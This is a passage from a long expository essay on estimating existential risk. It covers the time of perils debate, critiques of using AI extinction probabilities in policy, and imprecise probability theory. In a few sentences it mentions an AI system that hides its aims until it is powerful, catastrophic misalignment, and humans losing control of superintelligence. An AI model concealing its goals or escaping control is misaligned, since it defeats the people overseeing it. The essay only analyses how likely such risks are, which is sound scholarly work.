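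Thorstad judged the hypothesis probably false and the arguments for it inconclusive. Chappell replies that a hypothesis can be probably false and still make the stakes very high. On the figures in the table, someone with 1% credence in the last row and 99% in the first should expect to gain about 201 centuries by removing this century's risk. Even with a credence of 1 in 20,000, the expected gain is 2 centuries, double what it would be without the hypothesis. To make the hypothesis irrelevant here, Thorstad would have to show that its probability is far below 1 in 20,000, not just that it is probably false.

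### Thorstad's reply

In *Epistemics (Part 10)* (2025), a post on his blog Reflective Altruism, Thorstad calls this way of arguing "the nontrivial probability gambit". When challenged to support a strong claim about the future, a longtermist offers no substantial new evidence and instead says that the claim deserves at least some modest probability, which is enough because the stakes are so large. Thorstad's example is the blogger Bentham's Bulldog, who gives a 0.01% chance to a future with 10^52 happy people, or 10^48 people in expectation. Reducing extinction risk by one part in 10^20 would then be worth 10^28 lives.

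Thorstad calls this the naming game and objects that anyone can play it for any conclusion. Pascal's Wager is the argument that people should believe in God because even a small chance of an infinite reward outweighs everything else. Its critics answer that a god who sends believers to hell also deserves some probability. Similarly, Thorstad invents a "time of carols", in which everyone in the future has to listen to Christmas carols for ever, and a "time of Carol", in which a dictator of that name tortures all living beings for a very long time. He thinks the right response is to argue that these futures are implausible, not to name a kind dictator to balance the cruel one. He asks longtermists to argue about plausibility in the same way for the futures they care about.

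Thorstad also thinks that most strong claims about the long-term future must have tiny probabilities. If two claims can't both be true, their probabilities can't add up to more than 1, so at most a hundred incompatible claims can have a probability of 1% each. People can invent far more than a hundred incompatible futures, so nearly all of them must have probabilities well below 1%. He would readily give the time of carols a probability below 10^-100.

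This is a more careful version of Cowen's point that all specific scenarios are unlikely. Both points are limited because they apply to each narrow description of the future, while a broad claim can cover a very large number of such descriptions. David Mathers, commenting on Thorstad's post, said that there are many more ways for risk to fall and stay low than for everyone to end up tied to a chair listening to carols. He thought it was more important that people generally don't want humanity to die and may go on trying to prevent it for millions of years, whereas hardly anyone will ever try to bring about the carol scenario.

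Thorstad's best argument concerns what the time of perils hypothesis has to include. The versions that produce very high values, he says, usually make four claims:

- existential risk is very high now, perhaps 10–20% this century;
- it will fall quickly and dramatically within a few centuries;
- the risk per century will fall by perhaps four or five orders of magnitude;
- it will then stay low, without exception, for something like a million or a billion years.

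Longtermists often add optimistic assumptions about how large and happy the population will become. Thorstad doesn't think it is obvious that the full set of assumptions deserves a probability near 1%.

To reach 1% for all four claims together, a person would have to give each claim a probability of about 32% on average, assuming the earlier ones are true. That may be less demanding than it looks, because the claims overlap. Anyone who accepts a fall of five orders of magnitude already accepts that it is dramatic. But the requirement that there be no exceptions is very demanding. In the last row of the table, suppose that one later century in fifty brings back a 20% risk, perhaps because someone invents a new weapon. Humanity could then expect about 250 centuries after this one instead of 100,000, and the gain from removing this century's risk would drop from 20,000 centuries to about 50.

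A defender of the hypothesis therefore needs a reason why risk would stay low, and Chappell suggests some in his comments under Thorstad's post. People might settle other star systems, or a superintelligent AI might make civilisation much safer. He accuses Thorstad of assuming that nobody could colonise another star system within the next two thousand years, and says he can't imagine being that confident about the limits of technology. He also thinks the researcher Carl Shulman has made a reasonably plausible case for long-term stability. These are reasons to give the hypothesis some credence, but they don't show whether that credence should be 1% or 0.001%.

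### The cost of repeating the move

Thorstad also warns that longtermists weaken their case when they use the gambit more than once. They may need it for the time of perils, for a huge future population, and for the moral theory that they should maximise expected value. If a project is valuable only when all three hold, its expected value falls with each use of the gambit.

How many times longtermists can use the gambit depends on the value they start with. Chappell quotes the philosophers Hilary Greaves and Christian Tarsney, who report that some longtermists think their best projects are at most 10 times as valuable as the best projects for people alive today, while others think they are more than 10,000 times as valuable. If these ratios leave out any doubt about the claims in question, one concession at 1% turns an advantage of 10 to 1 into a disadvantage of 1 to 10, and two cancel an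 advantage of 10,000 to 1. But after thirteen such concessions, the blogger's 10^28 lives would still leave an expected 100 lives. Thorstad says that using the gambit twice in a week is how to go bankrupt, which is true of the more modest longtermists but not of someone who starts with 10^28 lives. To rebut arguments that rely on such large figures, he has to show that some of the probabilities are extremely low.

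Repeated concessions also cause trouble for longtermists who think it reasonable to ignore sufficiently tiny probabilities. Émile Borel, a French mathematician, suggested ignoring anything below about 1 in a million, while the philosopher Bradley Monton proposes a threshold of 5 in 10^16. Greaves and the philosopher William MacAskill suggested that a billion dollars of well-aimed spending would have at least a 1 in 100,000 chance of preventing an existential catastrophe from AI, which is above both thresholds. If the spending matters only when a further claim with a probability of 1% is true, the chance falls to 1 in 10 million, which is below Borel's threshold. Six such claims would bring it below Monton's.

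People may also have duties to those around them that limit how much they should do for future generations. Greaves and MacAskill argue that enough good is at stake in the long-term future to override these duties. Thorstad points out that longtermist projects must then be much better than the alternatives, which leaves longtermists less room for concessions than if the projects only had to be slightly better.

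### What Chappell and Thorstad disagree about

Chappell replied that Thorstad had misread him. He said that his 1% was only an illustration, and that he was explaining how expected value works, not trying to persuade anyone who thinks the right probability is negligible. He thought Thorstad was wrong to treat "probably false" as settling the matter. Chappell calls this mistake the "best model fallacy", which means calculating expected value using only the model one considers most likely to be true.

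Thorstad replied that his academic readers already know uncertainty matters. He had left his own probability for the time of perils out of the paper because its arguments weren't enough to support one, and referees would rightly have made him remove it. When he calls the arguments inconclusive, he means to let readers decide how low the probability should be.

Both men have a point. A reader of the 2022 argument needs to know whether the hypothesis is unlikely or almost impossible, and "inconclusive" is compatible with either. But if Chappell's 1% is just an illustration, as he says, his rule shows only that the stakes are high for anyone whose credence in a model with vast stakes is large enough. Neither gives a credence for the time of perils in this exchange, although whether the stakes are high depends on it more than on anything else. So the longtermist argument reduces the need for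 a precise estimate of the risk this century, but it requires at least a rough estimate of how likely the risk is to stay low for thousands of centuries, which is even harder to judge.

Thorstad and Chappell also disagree about who has to provide the evidence. Thorstad thinks that strong and implausible claims should get trivial probabilities until someone argues otherwise. Chappell replies that people disagree about which claims are implausible, and he finds some of Thorstad's confident dismissals implausible too. Neither can settle the dispute by appealing to a default, since a credence of 10^-15 is also a strong claim about the future.

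### Who is overconfident?

The commenter tobycrisford made a related point under Chappell's original post. In the commenter's example, person A gives the time of perils hypothesis a credence of 10% and person B gives it 10^-20, so B sounds wildly overconfident. But A sounds overconfident when the question is how likely humanity is to die out in the 50th century if it survives until then. B might say 1 in 1,000, while A, according to the commenter, has to give an extremely small number, because a very long future is possible only if the risk in almost every century is close to zero.

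Chappell suggested that A could also put the risk at 1 in 1,000 for the 50th century and have it halve every century after that. The commenter objected that A would then put the risk in the 100th century at about 1 in 10^18, which seems absurdly precise for such a distant time. But he soon withdrew the objection, because he realised that the risk could fall much more slowly, to 1 in 100 in the 100th century and 1 in a million in the millionth. Those estimates are not overconfident, since anyone who has seen humanity survive a million centuries has good evidence that the typical risk per century is low. He said the expected value of the future would still be infinite.

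Whether he was right to withdraw depends on how fast the risk falls. Suppose the risk in century *N* is *c*/*N*, where *c* is a constant. The commenter considered only *c* = 1. Starting from the end of the 20th century, the chance of surviving to the end of century *N* is then

20/21 × 21/22 × ... × (*N* − 1)/*N* = 20/*N*

because everything else cancels. If *c* = 2, the same method gives (19 × 20)/((*N* − 1) × *N*), or roughly 400/*N*². In general, the chance of survival falls roughly as *N* to the power of −*c*. Adding up these chances for every century from the 21st onwards gives the expected number of further centuries.

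| Up to century | Chance of surviving, *c* = 1 | Expected centuries so far, *c* = 1 | Chance of surviving, *c* = 2 | Expected centuries so far, *c* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 5 | 32 | 1 in 26 | 15.2 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 50 | 78 | 1 in 2,600 | 18.6 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 50,000 | 216 | 1 in 2.6 billion | 19.0 |

With *c* = 1, the expected number of centuries grows without limit, as the commenter said. With *c* = 2, it never exceeds 19. The risk in the 100th century is 1% in the first case and 2% in the second, and nobody could claim to know which is right. The total is finite for any *c* above 1, and at *c* = 1.1 it is about 199 centuries.

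The unlimited total also grows extremely slowly. If nothing could survive for more than a trillion years, *c* = 1 would give about 400 further centuries, and removing this century's risk would add about 20. With *c* = 2, the gain would be only 2. Both gains are tiny compared with the 20,000 centuries in the earlier example, so if every century has the same value, a pattern of this kind doesn't raise the stakes nearly as much as the time of perils hypothesis does. If later centuries are more valuable, the total value can be unlimited even with *c* = 2. This happens if the value of a century grows in proportion to *N*, for instance because the population keeps growing.

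On this way of counting, Ord's estimate of 1 in 6 for the coming century corresponds to a *c* of about 3.5, which leaves only seven further centuries in expectation. People who think current risk is that high but still expect a long future must assume that the risk will at some point fall much faster than this, as the time of perils hypothesis does.

A simpler reply to the charge of overconfidence doesn't depend on *c*. Person A gives the time of perils only 10%, and she can spread the rest over more dangerous futures. Suppose she puts the other 90% on the path with *c* = 2, and takes the time of perils to mean a 20% risk this century and 0.001% in each later one. If humanity reaches the 50th century, its survival will be evidence for the time of perils, the safer path, and her credence in it should rise from 10% to about 35%. She would still give 65% to a path on which the risk in that century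 is 4%, so her overall estimate would be about 2.6%. That is higher than B's 1 in 1,000 and not vanishingly small. Her estimate would be tiny only for a much later century, assuming humanity had survived until then. She can therefore answer the commenter's question without overconfidence, but she still needs evidence for her original 10%.

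## The case against using these figures in public policy

A government that restricts a technology because of an estimated 10% chance of catastrophe owes people an explanation of that estimate, unlike a person who merely believes it. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), Princeton University computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that nobody has a good explanation to give.

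They claim that forecasts of extinction from AI are, at present, too unreliable to support public policy. They don't object in principle to giving probabilities to unique events, and largely agree with Scott Alexander on that question. They accept forecasts of extinction as an academic exercise and think companies may find them useful. They would even like governments to use forecasts of more ordinary developments, such as AI's effects on jobs. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, they again called it "unviable" to set AI policy by weighing costs and benefits with probabilities of extinction from AI. *At a glance*, an index of their writing that runs to August 2026, still lists the 2024 essay as foundational.

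### Three ways to justify a probability

According to Narayanan and Kapoor, a forecaster can try to convince a sceptic by induction from past cases, by deduction from a theory, or by personal judgement backed by a record of skill.

Insurers estimate a driver's risk by induction from past accidents. Using a different but equally sensible set of accidents might change the estimate by 20%, which is accurate enough to sell insurance. Political events are harder, but the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock has suggested comparing a Greek exit from the euro with failed negotiations or forced currency conversions. For extinction from AI, people have tried comparisons with animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these helps with the two main uncertainties, whether anyone will build superintelligent AI and whether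 people would lose control of it. This is slightly too strong, since Ord's comparison with orangutans does bear on the second. But nobody could derive a percentage from that comparison, and Narayanan and Kapoor accept that past cases can offer insights without numbers.

The next month, Molly Hickman, a product manager at the forecasting platform Metaculus, published a reply, *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024), in which she points out that nuclear escalation has no clear reference class either. She cites the nuclear policy expert James Acton, who compared forecasting it to predicting the 2024 American election from the results of contests before 1804. Acton still recommends trying, partly because the attempt raises useful questions, such as how a Ukrainian move to retake Crimea would change the odds. This reasoning supports making estimates more than it supports the resulting number.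 Hickman comes close to agreeing when she says that policymakers should care less about the exact spread of estimates than about what might lead to a catastrophe.

Researchers can estimate the risk from asteroids by deduction, with some help from induction. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can work out how quickly impacts become rarer as their energy increases. Suppose, with invented figures, that 1,000 objects a century hit the Earth with at least a certain energy, 100 with at least ten times that energy, and 10 with at least a hundred times that energy. If the pattern continues, an impact with at least a million times the energy of the smallest should happen about once in 1,000 centuries, even though nobody has ever seen one. Data from nuclear weapons tests and some physics show how big an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin agriculture worldwide.

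Nobody knows a similar law for AI. Counting minor AI accidents would help estimate the chance of a takeover only if the same process produced both, and an AI system that hid its aims until it was powerful might cause no minor accidents. Some researchers estimate how much computing power human-level AI needs by comparing it with the brain, but Narayanan and Kapoor consider this much less reliable than the asteroid calculation and irrelevant to whether people would keep control. Carlsmith's argument has the form of a deduction from six premises, but he chose the probability of each by his own judgement.

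In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor called catastrophic misalignment, in which an advanced AI acts against its developers' intentions, a "speculative" risk. They mean that the true risk may be zero and that research might reveal this. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers briefly gave a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, before further measurements settled the question. The comparison helps their opponents, because 2% was a good estimate until the new measurements arrived, based on a reliable theory of orbits. The lack of such a theory counts against the AI estimates, and calling the risk speculative adds little to that objection.

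Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster who relies on judgement, the remaining option, still needs past cases or a theory, and merely avoids having to explain them. The forecaster asks to be trusted because of a good record. But skill at predicting elections wouldn't make anyone believe the same forecaster about an alien landing, and Narayanan and Kapoor think extinction from AI is just as remote from the questions on which forecasters have proved themselves. They add that estimates differ by orders of magnitude even among experts, and that no realistic number of scored forecasts could expose someone who exaggerates rare dangers.

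Critics also use advice from Nick Bostrom against the forecasters. Like Ngo, Bostrom wants an estimate to allow for flaws in the model behind it. No model can calculate that allowance, so anyone who follows his advice has to guess. Asteroid estimates need the same allowance, so a guess alone can't disqualify an estimate. But without the guesswork, astronomers would still have a calculation, while people who forecast extinction from AI would have almost nothing.

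### Do numbers make forecasters accountable?

Hickman thinks that people who publish numbers risk their reputations. If someone is repeatedly surprised by how fast AI improves, we should trust them less when they dismiss it as hype. She describes how Metaculus users put the chance of a Russian invasion of Ukraine at 34% in mid-December 2021, 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February, two weeks before Russia invaded. On 9 February, Al Jazeera had published an article headed "No, Russia Will Not Invade Ukraine".

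Narayanan and Kapoor accept that predicting AI milestones well is evidence that a forecaster will predict later ones well, but they doubt that it shows much about the forecaster's ability to predict AI's consequences. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they discuss Daniel Kokotajlo, who in 2021 wrote a detailed forecast of AI up to 2026. They call his technical predictions "eerily accurate" but say that he was mostly wrong about even the direction of AI's effects on society, which he conceded. One forecaster doesn't prove much, but extinction would be an effect on society, so his case is a reason not to assume that people who predict milestones well can also predict the risk of extinction.

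People can also check whether someone's beliefs are consistent when they are stated as numbers, as one of Hickman's examples shows by accident. She imagines someone who puts existential risk from AI at one in a million. This person sees a 1% chance that a cyberattack using AI will shut down the American power grid for a day, and would raise the estimate of existential risk to one in a thousand if it happened. These beliefs contradict each other, because a 1% chance of the attack multiplied by a one-in-a-thousand risk after it already gives one in 100,000, ten times the original estimate. Nobody could have found the mistake if the person had only called the risk "negligible" and promised to worry more after an attack.

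Narayanan and Kapoor argue against using numbers with the example of Lina Khan. As chair of the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection and competition agency, Khan said she was a techno-optimist because she put the chance of doom at only 15%. They say this is about a thousand times higher than any figure they would call optimistic. They conclude that experts turn vague fears into numbers and officials turn the numbers back into vague feelings. But if Khan had only said she was an optimist, nobody would have noticed how much her view differed from those of other people who use the word.

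### What a state owes the people it restricts

A law based on a forecast binds even people who reject the forecast. Narayanan and Kapoor rely on the liberal democratic principle that the state should not limit freedom because of "controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject". Officials who act on a probability must therefore be able to explain it to the public, and they need the forecaster to give them that explanation. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a ban on releasing AI models openly, which would harm everyone who benefits from such models because of a danger that may not exist.

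In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor added that there is no obvious way to count a violation of this principle in a cost-benefit calculation. Requiring a licence to develop an AI model limits someone's freedom, while paying for better defences does not. They cite the campaign against California's AI safety bill. Some of the bill's opponents were companies protecting their interests, but others were scholars and advocates. In Narayanan and Kapoor's experience, most of this second group thought the government was exceeding its authority.

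This is a good argument against relying on an unexplained number but a weaker one against restrictions, because a legislator can leave out the number and give the reasons. Carlsmith's report, for instance, contains a long argument that citizens could examine. Reasonable people can reject that argument, but they can also reject the belief that advanced AI is safe enough to build, and a government that permits the work exposes everyone to whatever danger there is. Narayanan and Kapoor treat a licence as a limit on freedom, but not exposure to this danger. That is a defensible moral view, but it needs an argument separate from the unreliability of forecasts.

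### Reasons to suspect that the estimates are too high

Narayanan and Kapoor think several pressures push estimates of extinction risk upwards. People often become AI researchers because they believe AI will change the world, and their colleagues reinforce the belief. Among people who work on AI safety, a high estimate can signal commitment to the cause. The forecasting community overlaps with effective altruism, a movement in which concern about AI is common, so people who already fear AI may be more likely to take up forecasting. In other subjects, events would eventually correct such a bias, but forecasters of extinction get little new evidence. Few participants in a large tournament on existential risk changed their minds, even though the organisers paid them for persuading others.

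Selection of this kind probably affects the estimates, but Narayanan and Kapoor don't measure how much. It could also push the estimates down. People who think AI is likely to kill everyone may refuse to build it, and those who do build it have careers and money that depend on its being safe enough to sell.

They also argue that the scoring rules reward exaggeration. Under the logarithmic rule, which Metaculus uses, a forecaster who gives 0% to something that then happens receives an infinite penalty. They mistakenly infer that an unsure forecaster should report the higher end of the range, an error their own footnote partly corrects. Suppose a forecaster gives equal credence to a risk of 0.01%, 0.1% and 10% (invented figures). Her expected score is best if she reports the average, 3.4%, not 10%. The average is far above the middle value of 0.1%, which they suggest we might intuitively call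 her true belief. But 3.4% is the probability of the event on her own assumptions, so reporting it isn't an exaggeration.

### A critique from inside the field

Cremer and Kemp (2021), both researchers at institutes for the study of existential risk, argue in *Democratising Risk* that their colleagues' definitions are too vague for anyone to repeat the assessment. Defining an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's potential leaves open what counts as potential and how much of it must be lost. Suppose two people both put extinction at 2% and a permanent return to life without agriculture at 3% (invented figures, for outcomes that exclude each other). If only one of them thinks that such a life wastes humanity's potential, that person will report an existential risk of 5% and the other will report 2%, although they agree about what is likely to happen. Cremer and Kemp add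 that journalists often mistake Ord's 1 in 6 estimate of existential risk for the chance of extinction.

They also think the field favours dangers that people know little about. Extensive data limit what anyone can plausibly claim about climate change. With so little data about AI, a complete story in which it kills everyone is easier to tell and harder to rule out. They worry that presenting Ord's estimates as numbers gives the public an impression of scientific authority that his method may not justify.

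Cremer and Kemp would replace lists of separate hazards with the methods of climate science, which also cover people's exposure, vulnerability and responses. For example, governments might one day spray particles into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet. Even if this seemed safe enough by itself, the hidden warming would return very quickly if a nuclear war stopped the spraying for long. A table with one row per hazard has no obvious place for such a combination. However, every combination needs a probability too. Climate scientists have data for some of these, but for AI the more realistic method would mostly require more guesses.

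Cremer and Kemp's other main worry is what governments do when they are frightened. The United States passed the Patriot Act 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and the threat of nuclear war led it to give the president sole power to launch its nuclear weapons. They therefore want assemblies of ordinary citizens to approve policies on existential risk. Their proposal resembles the legitimacy argument, but an assembly could vote for a ban that some reasonable people reject, which Narayanan and Kapoor's principle seems to forbid.

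The two pairs also disagree about stopping AI. Cremer and Kemp criticise their field for rarely considering bans on dangerous technologies, and they cite a 1976 treaty against using weather modification in war as evidence that bans can work. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to reject restrictions on AI development. Both pairs distrust the figures, so a government that shares their distrust still needs other reasons to choose between their policies.

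### Who has to prove what

Narayanan and Kapoor reach their conclusion by also placing the burden of proof on people who use high estimates to argue for limits on freedom. Those people must justify the estimates and answer the charge of bias. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that forecasters might also have reasons to underestimate the risk, but they find these reasons less persuasive and don't discuss them, because nobody is calling for restrictions on the basis of low estimates.

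They gave a more flexible version of the rule in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), which is mainly about people misusing AI. They were answering the journalist Derek Thompson, who had argued in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026) that AI's unpredictable dangers set it apart from earlier technologies. Under the new version, a measure needs more justification if it:

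- acts against a harm that nobody has yet demonstrated;
- burdens people who are not directly responsible for the harm;
- bypasses the normal process of making laws.

They accept that precaution is sometimes right. But the first condition counts against every measure to prevent extinction, because nobody can demonstrate that harm in advance. They had already noted in 2024 that concrete evidence might come too late.

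A reader who commented on the 2024 essay questioned Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that restrictions on AI development are "likely to increase x-risk", asking how they could know this if nobody can estimate the risk. One possible answer is that we can know whether a policy raises or lowers a risk without knowing how large the risk is, just as we can know that smoke alarms save lives without knowing how often houses burn down. Narayanan and Kapoor gave some reasons of this kind in 2025, arguing that if only a few companies are allowed to build powerful AI, many products will share the same weaknesses and fewer outside researchers will be able to study them.

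In the same essay, however, Narayanan and Kapoor concede that policies that make ordinary AI safer could make a superintelligence harder to control, and vice versa. So the effect of a restriction depends on which kind of AI is coming. Suppose, using invented figures, that a restriction would lower the risk by 5 percentage points if superintelligence is coming and raise it by 0.5 points if it isn't. The restriction would then raise the overall risk only if the chance of superintelligence is below 1 in 11. Anyone who says that restrictions will probably increase the risk is relying on an estimate of this kind, and Narayanan and Kapoor have argued that nobody can justify one. Their position is easier to defend where they say only that restrictions "might" make things worse.

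Someone can reject their rule about the burden of proof and still accept their arguments about induction, deduction and judgement, which don't depend on how the number is used. Another comment under the 2024 essay strengthens the case by pointing out that a government needs to know how much a policy would change the risk, which a single probability of doom doesn't show. Climate scientists can compare a policy with a future in which nobody tries to cut emissions. AI has no such baseline, because companies try to make their systems controllable anyway in order to sell them. Ord gives a higher total for a humanity that mostly ignores the risks, but that figure doesn't show what any particular law would achieve.

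Without the rule, though, the suspicion of bias doesn't justify lowering the estimates, since Narayanan and Kapoor looked for errors in only one direction. Allowing the technology also stops being the default. An official who dismisses an estimate of 10% because no reference class, theory or record supports it would have to dismiss 0.01% for the same reason, and would need to justify allowing the technology as carefully as restricting it.

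## The case for ranges and for separate measures of ignorance

If an official concludes that the evidence on existential risk is too thin to support a single probability, some philosophers and statisticians would recommend that she give a range instead. Under a recent proposal for AI risk, she could still give a single probability, as long as she also reported how strong the evidence is on each side and how much she doesn't know.

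### A committee of probabilities

In the standard theory, a person's beliefs form a single probability function, which gives every claim a number and obeys the usual rules of probability. Someone with an imprecise credence has a set of these functions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares the set to a committee whose members each have a precise opinion on everything. A claim's lower probability is the lowest that any member gives it, and its upper probability is the highest. When new evidence arrives, each member updates by Bayes's theorem, and the range changes accordingly.

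A person with an imprecise credence holds a range of probabilities, with no best guess within it. Suppose her range for an AI catastrophe runs from 1% to 40%, the same spread that Carlsmith reported around his best guess of 5%. She accepts whatever holds for every probability in that range, for instance that catastrophe is less likely than heads on a fair coin. She has no view on whether it is more likely than rolling a six, because one in six falls inside her range.

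Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, argues against such ranges but gives a good example of their appeal. A stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a travel-sized tube of toothpaste out of a bag. Probabilities of 18%, 54% and 91% that the next item will be toothpaste all seem arbitrary, and a range such as 10% to 80% seems more honest. A faster computer wouldn't help, because the problem is a lack of evidence.

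Elga quotes three leading defenders of this view. The philosopher Isaac Levi held that a definite number can be "unwarranted and arbitrary" on the available evidence. The statistician Peter Walley thought lack of information was the most important reason for using imprecise probabilities. The philosopher James Joyce holds that someone with incomplete or ambiguous evidence should keep every probability function that the evidence doesn't exclude. Joyce would therefore give the well-tested coin a probability of 50% and the bent coin a range from 0 to 100%.

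Defenders of single probabilities reply that they can tell the two coins apart, because the 50% for the tested coin is more resilient. But resilience doesn't explain why many people would rather bet on the tested coin when both bets have the same expected value. The economist Daniel Ellsberg made this problem famous with an urn of 90 marbles, 30 of them red and the rest blue or yellow in an unknown mixture. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, but would also rather bet on "not red" than on "not blue". With a single probability for each colour, the first choice implies that red is more likely than blue and the second implies the opposite. With a range of 0 to 2/3 for blue, both choices can make sense, because each time the person picks the bet whose odds she knows. People may also avoid the unknown odds because anyone offered a bet in real life has reason to suspect that the other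 side knows something, and a person with precise probabilities can allow for that.

A better argument for ranges is that spreading credence evenly gives different probabilities depending on how the risk is described. Suppose someone knows only that the risk of extinction is constant and lies between 1% and 50% per century (invented limits). If she spreads her credence evenly over these percentages, she gives an 18% chance that the risk is below 10%. But she could instead describe the risk by the average wait until extinction, which is between 2 and 100 centuries. A risk below 10% means a wait of more than 10 centuries, which has a 92% chance if she spreads her credence evenly over the waits. The philosopher Jake Chandler has used this kind of example to argue that nobody can suspend judgement with a single probability function. Using the set of all the functions avoids the problem because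 the set is the same under either description.

Ranges can also come from precise figures. Suppose engineers know that each of two safeguards on an AI system fails 10% of the time (again invented), but not whether the same fault would disable both. The chance that both fail could then be anywhere from 0 to 10%. Multiplying the two figures gives 1%, but that is correct only if the failures are independent, which the engineers have no evidence for.

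### Elga's two bets

Elga objects that a person with a range can't say how she would act on it. He imagines offering her two bets on the same claim, one straight after the other. She knows in advance that both are coming, she cares only about money, and she will learn nothing new in between. With a range of 10% to 80% for the claim, she faces these payoffs:

| | If the claim is true | If it is false | Expected value at 10% | Expected value at 80% |
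|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet A | loses $10 | wins $15 | +$12.50 | −$5 |
| Bet B | wins $15 | loses $10 | −$7.50 | +$10 |
| Both bets | wins $5 | wins $5 | +$5 | +$5 |

Anyone with a single probability will take at least one of the bets, because A is attractive below 60% and B is attractive above 40%. But each bet is attractive at some probabilities in the range and unattractive at others, so a person with the range seems free to refuse A and then B. If she refuses both, she has turned down a certain $5.

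Elga considers several ways to rule out refusing both bets. The bettor could act as if her probability were the midpoint of her range, 45%, but then she must value a ticket that pays $100 if the claim is true at exactly $45. That is as arbitrary as the single probability she was trying to avoid. A second proposal is that refusing A should narrow her range to between 60% and 80%, so that she accepts B. By the same rule, someone who puts on a raincoat should become more confident that it will rain. A third proposal is that she may refuse either bet but not both. Elga replies that B offers the same money whether or not she refused A, and money is all she cares about.

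In *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* (2012), he accepts that he had missed a rule that lets her escape his argument. Under this rule, she chooses whatever has the best worst-case expected value across her range. She foresees that if she takes A, she will also take B, because a certain $5 is better than a possible expected loss. If she refuses A, she will also refuse B and get nothing, so she takes both. However, following this rule sometimes means paying to avoid learning something relevant.

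Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, argue that Elga's assumptions about sequences of choices are too strong, and defend rules that allow a person to refuse both bets. Such rules are harder to accept when she knows from the start that she will be offered both. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, even if every rule failed, a range might still correctly describe what she believes.

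People still use Elga's paper in arguments about the far future. A 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum that borrows its title, *subjective probabilities should be sharp*, relies on it to dismiss an argument that nobody has an impartial reason to prefer any action to another. That argument depends on imprecise probabilities, so it fails if rational people never have them. But Elga now accepts that one rule escapes his objection, so his paper can't settle the matter. His argument also doesn't favour any particular number, and neither do the betting arguments of Ramsey and de Finetti.

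### Learning with a range

The philosopher Roger White devised a case in which a probability range gets wider for no apparent reason. You know nothing about a claim, X, but White knows whether it is true. He paints over the markings on a fair coin so that you can't tell which side is heads. He then writes whichever of "X" and "not X" is true on the heads side, and the other on the tails side. He tosses the coin, and you see it land with "X" facing up.

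Before the toss, you gave heads exactly 50%. Now you know that the coin landed heads if X is true and tails if it isn't, so your probability for heads must equal your probability for X. If your probability for X was a range from 0 to 100%, your probability for heads is now that range too. It would have widened in the same way if "not X" had landed facing up. Philosophers call this effect "dilation".

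White adds that you could have predicted this. According to Bas van Fraassen's Reflection Principle, your credence today should match what you expect it to be later. If so, you should have given heads a range of 0 to 100% before the toss, which is absurd for a fair coin. Topey concludes in *Coin flips, credences, and the Reflection Principle* that people who share Joyce's view must either find a compelling reason to reject the principle or admit that the right credences here are precise.

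The usual reply is that no member of the committee does anything unreasonable. A member who gives X 90% will give heads 90% if "X" lands facing up and 10% if "not X" does. The two results are equally likely, so before the toss this member expects to give heads 50% on average, as the principle requires. The committee's range for heads is the same after either result, but the members near the top of the range after one result are near the bottom after the other. The result also changes the credence in heads of anyone with a precise credence in X other than 50%.

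This reply explains why dilation happens, but it doesn't make the result much easier to accept. Suppose you give some claim exactly 50%, and an expert whose reliability is completely unknown to you endorses it. If the expert is right 90% of the time, you should move to 90%, and if 10% of the time, to 10%. With a range of 0 to 100% for the expert's reliability, you end up with the same range for the claim. Most people would ignore the expert and stay at 50%. In the standard theory, a person never expects free information to make their decisions worse, and dilation undermines this result for people who use ranges.

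Belief inertia is the opposite problem, in which the range never narrows. Suppose someone starts with a range of 0 to 100% and then gets evidence that is 10,000 times more probable if the claim is true than if it is false. A committee member who started at 1% moves to 99%. But one who started at 1 in a billion only gets to about 1 in 100,000, and one who started at 1 in 10 trillion gets to 1 in a billion. Whatever probability we choose, some member ends up there, so the range is still 0 to 100%.

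Walley accepted this. He thought complete ignorance was a trivial state from which nobody should expect to learn, and that a range just short of it would work. But how far short the range falls matters, as these invented starting ranges show.

| Starting range | After evidence with a likelihood ratio of 10 | After evidence with a likelihood ratio of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 100% | 0 to 100% | 0 to 100% |
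| 0.001% to 99% | 0.01% to 99.9% | 9% to 99.9999% |
| 1% to 99% | 9% to 99.9% | 99% to 99.9999% |

The same strong evidence raises the lower end of a range to 9% if it started at 0.001% and to 99% if it started at 1%. Someone who adopted a range because no exact number had enough support now needs an exact number for each end. *Evidentialism, Inertia, and Imprecise Probability* describes this kind of dilemma for people who say that beliefs should reflect only the evidence, because ways of escaping inertia seem to bring in something other than evidence.

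Vallinder suggests in *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia* that inertia is quite a general problem. Bradley (2022) replies in *How to be an imprecise impermissivist* that it is not an issue for a large class of imprecise credences. One possible solution is to drop any committee member who considered the evidence extremely improbable before it arrived, but nobody has worked out exactly how to do this. For existential risk, the column for weak evidence matters most, and even the narrowest starting range in that column stays very wide.

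Ranges are also harder to score than single probabilities. Forecasting tournaments try to use strictly proper scoring rules, which give a forecaster the best expected score only if she reports what she believes. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler's *Scoring Imprecise Credences* (2016) relies on a proof that no such rule exists for imprecise probabilities. So a forecaster who says "1% to 40%" can't be held to account the way one who says "5%" can, even on questions that will be answered by next year.

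The width of a range also does not show how much someone knows. If one witness says that a coin favours heads and an equally reliable witness says that it favours tails, the range may be as wide as it was before either spoke, although there is now more evidence. This is a reason to report the evidence and the ignorance separately.

### Belief and Plausibility

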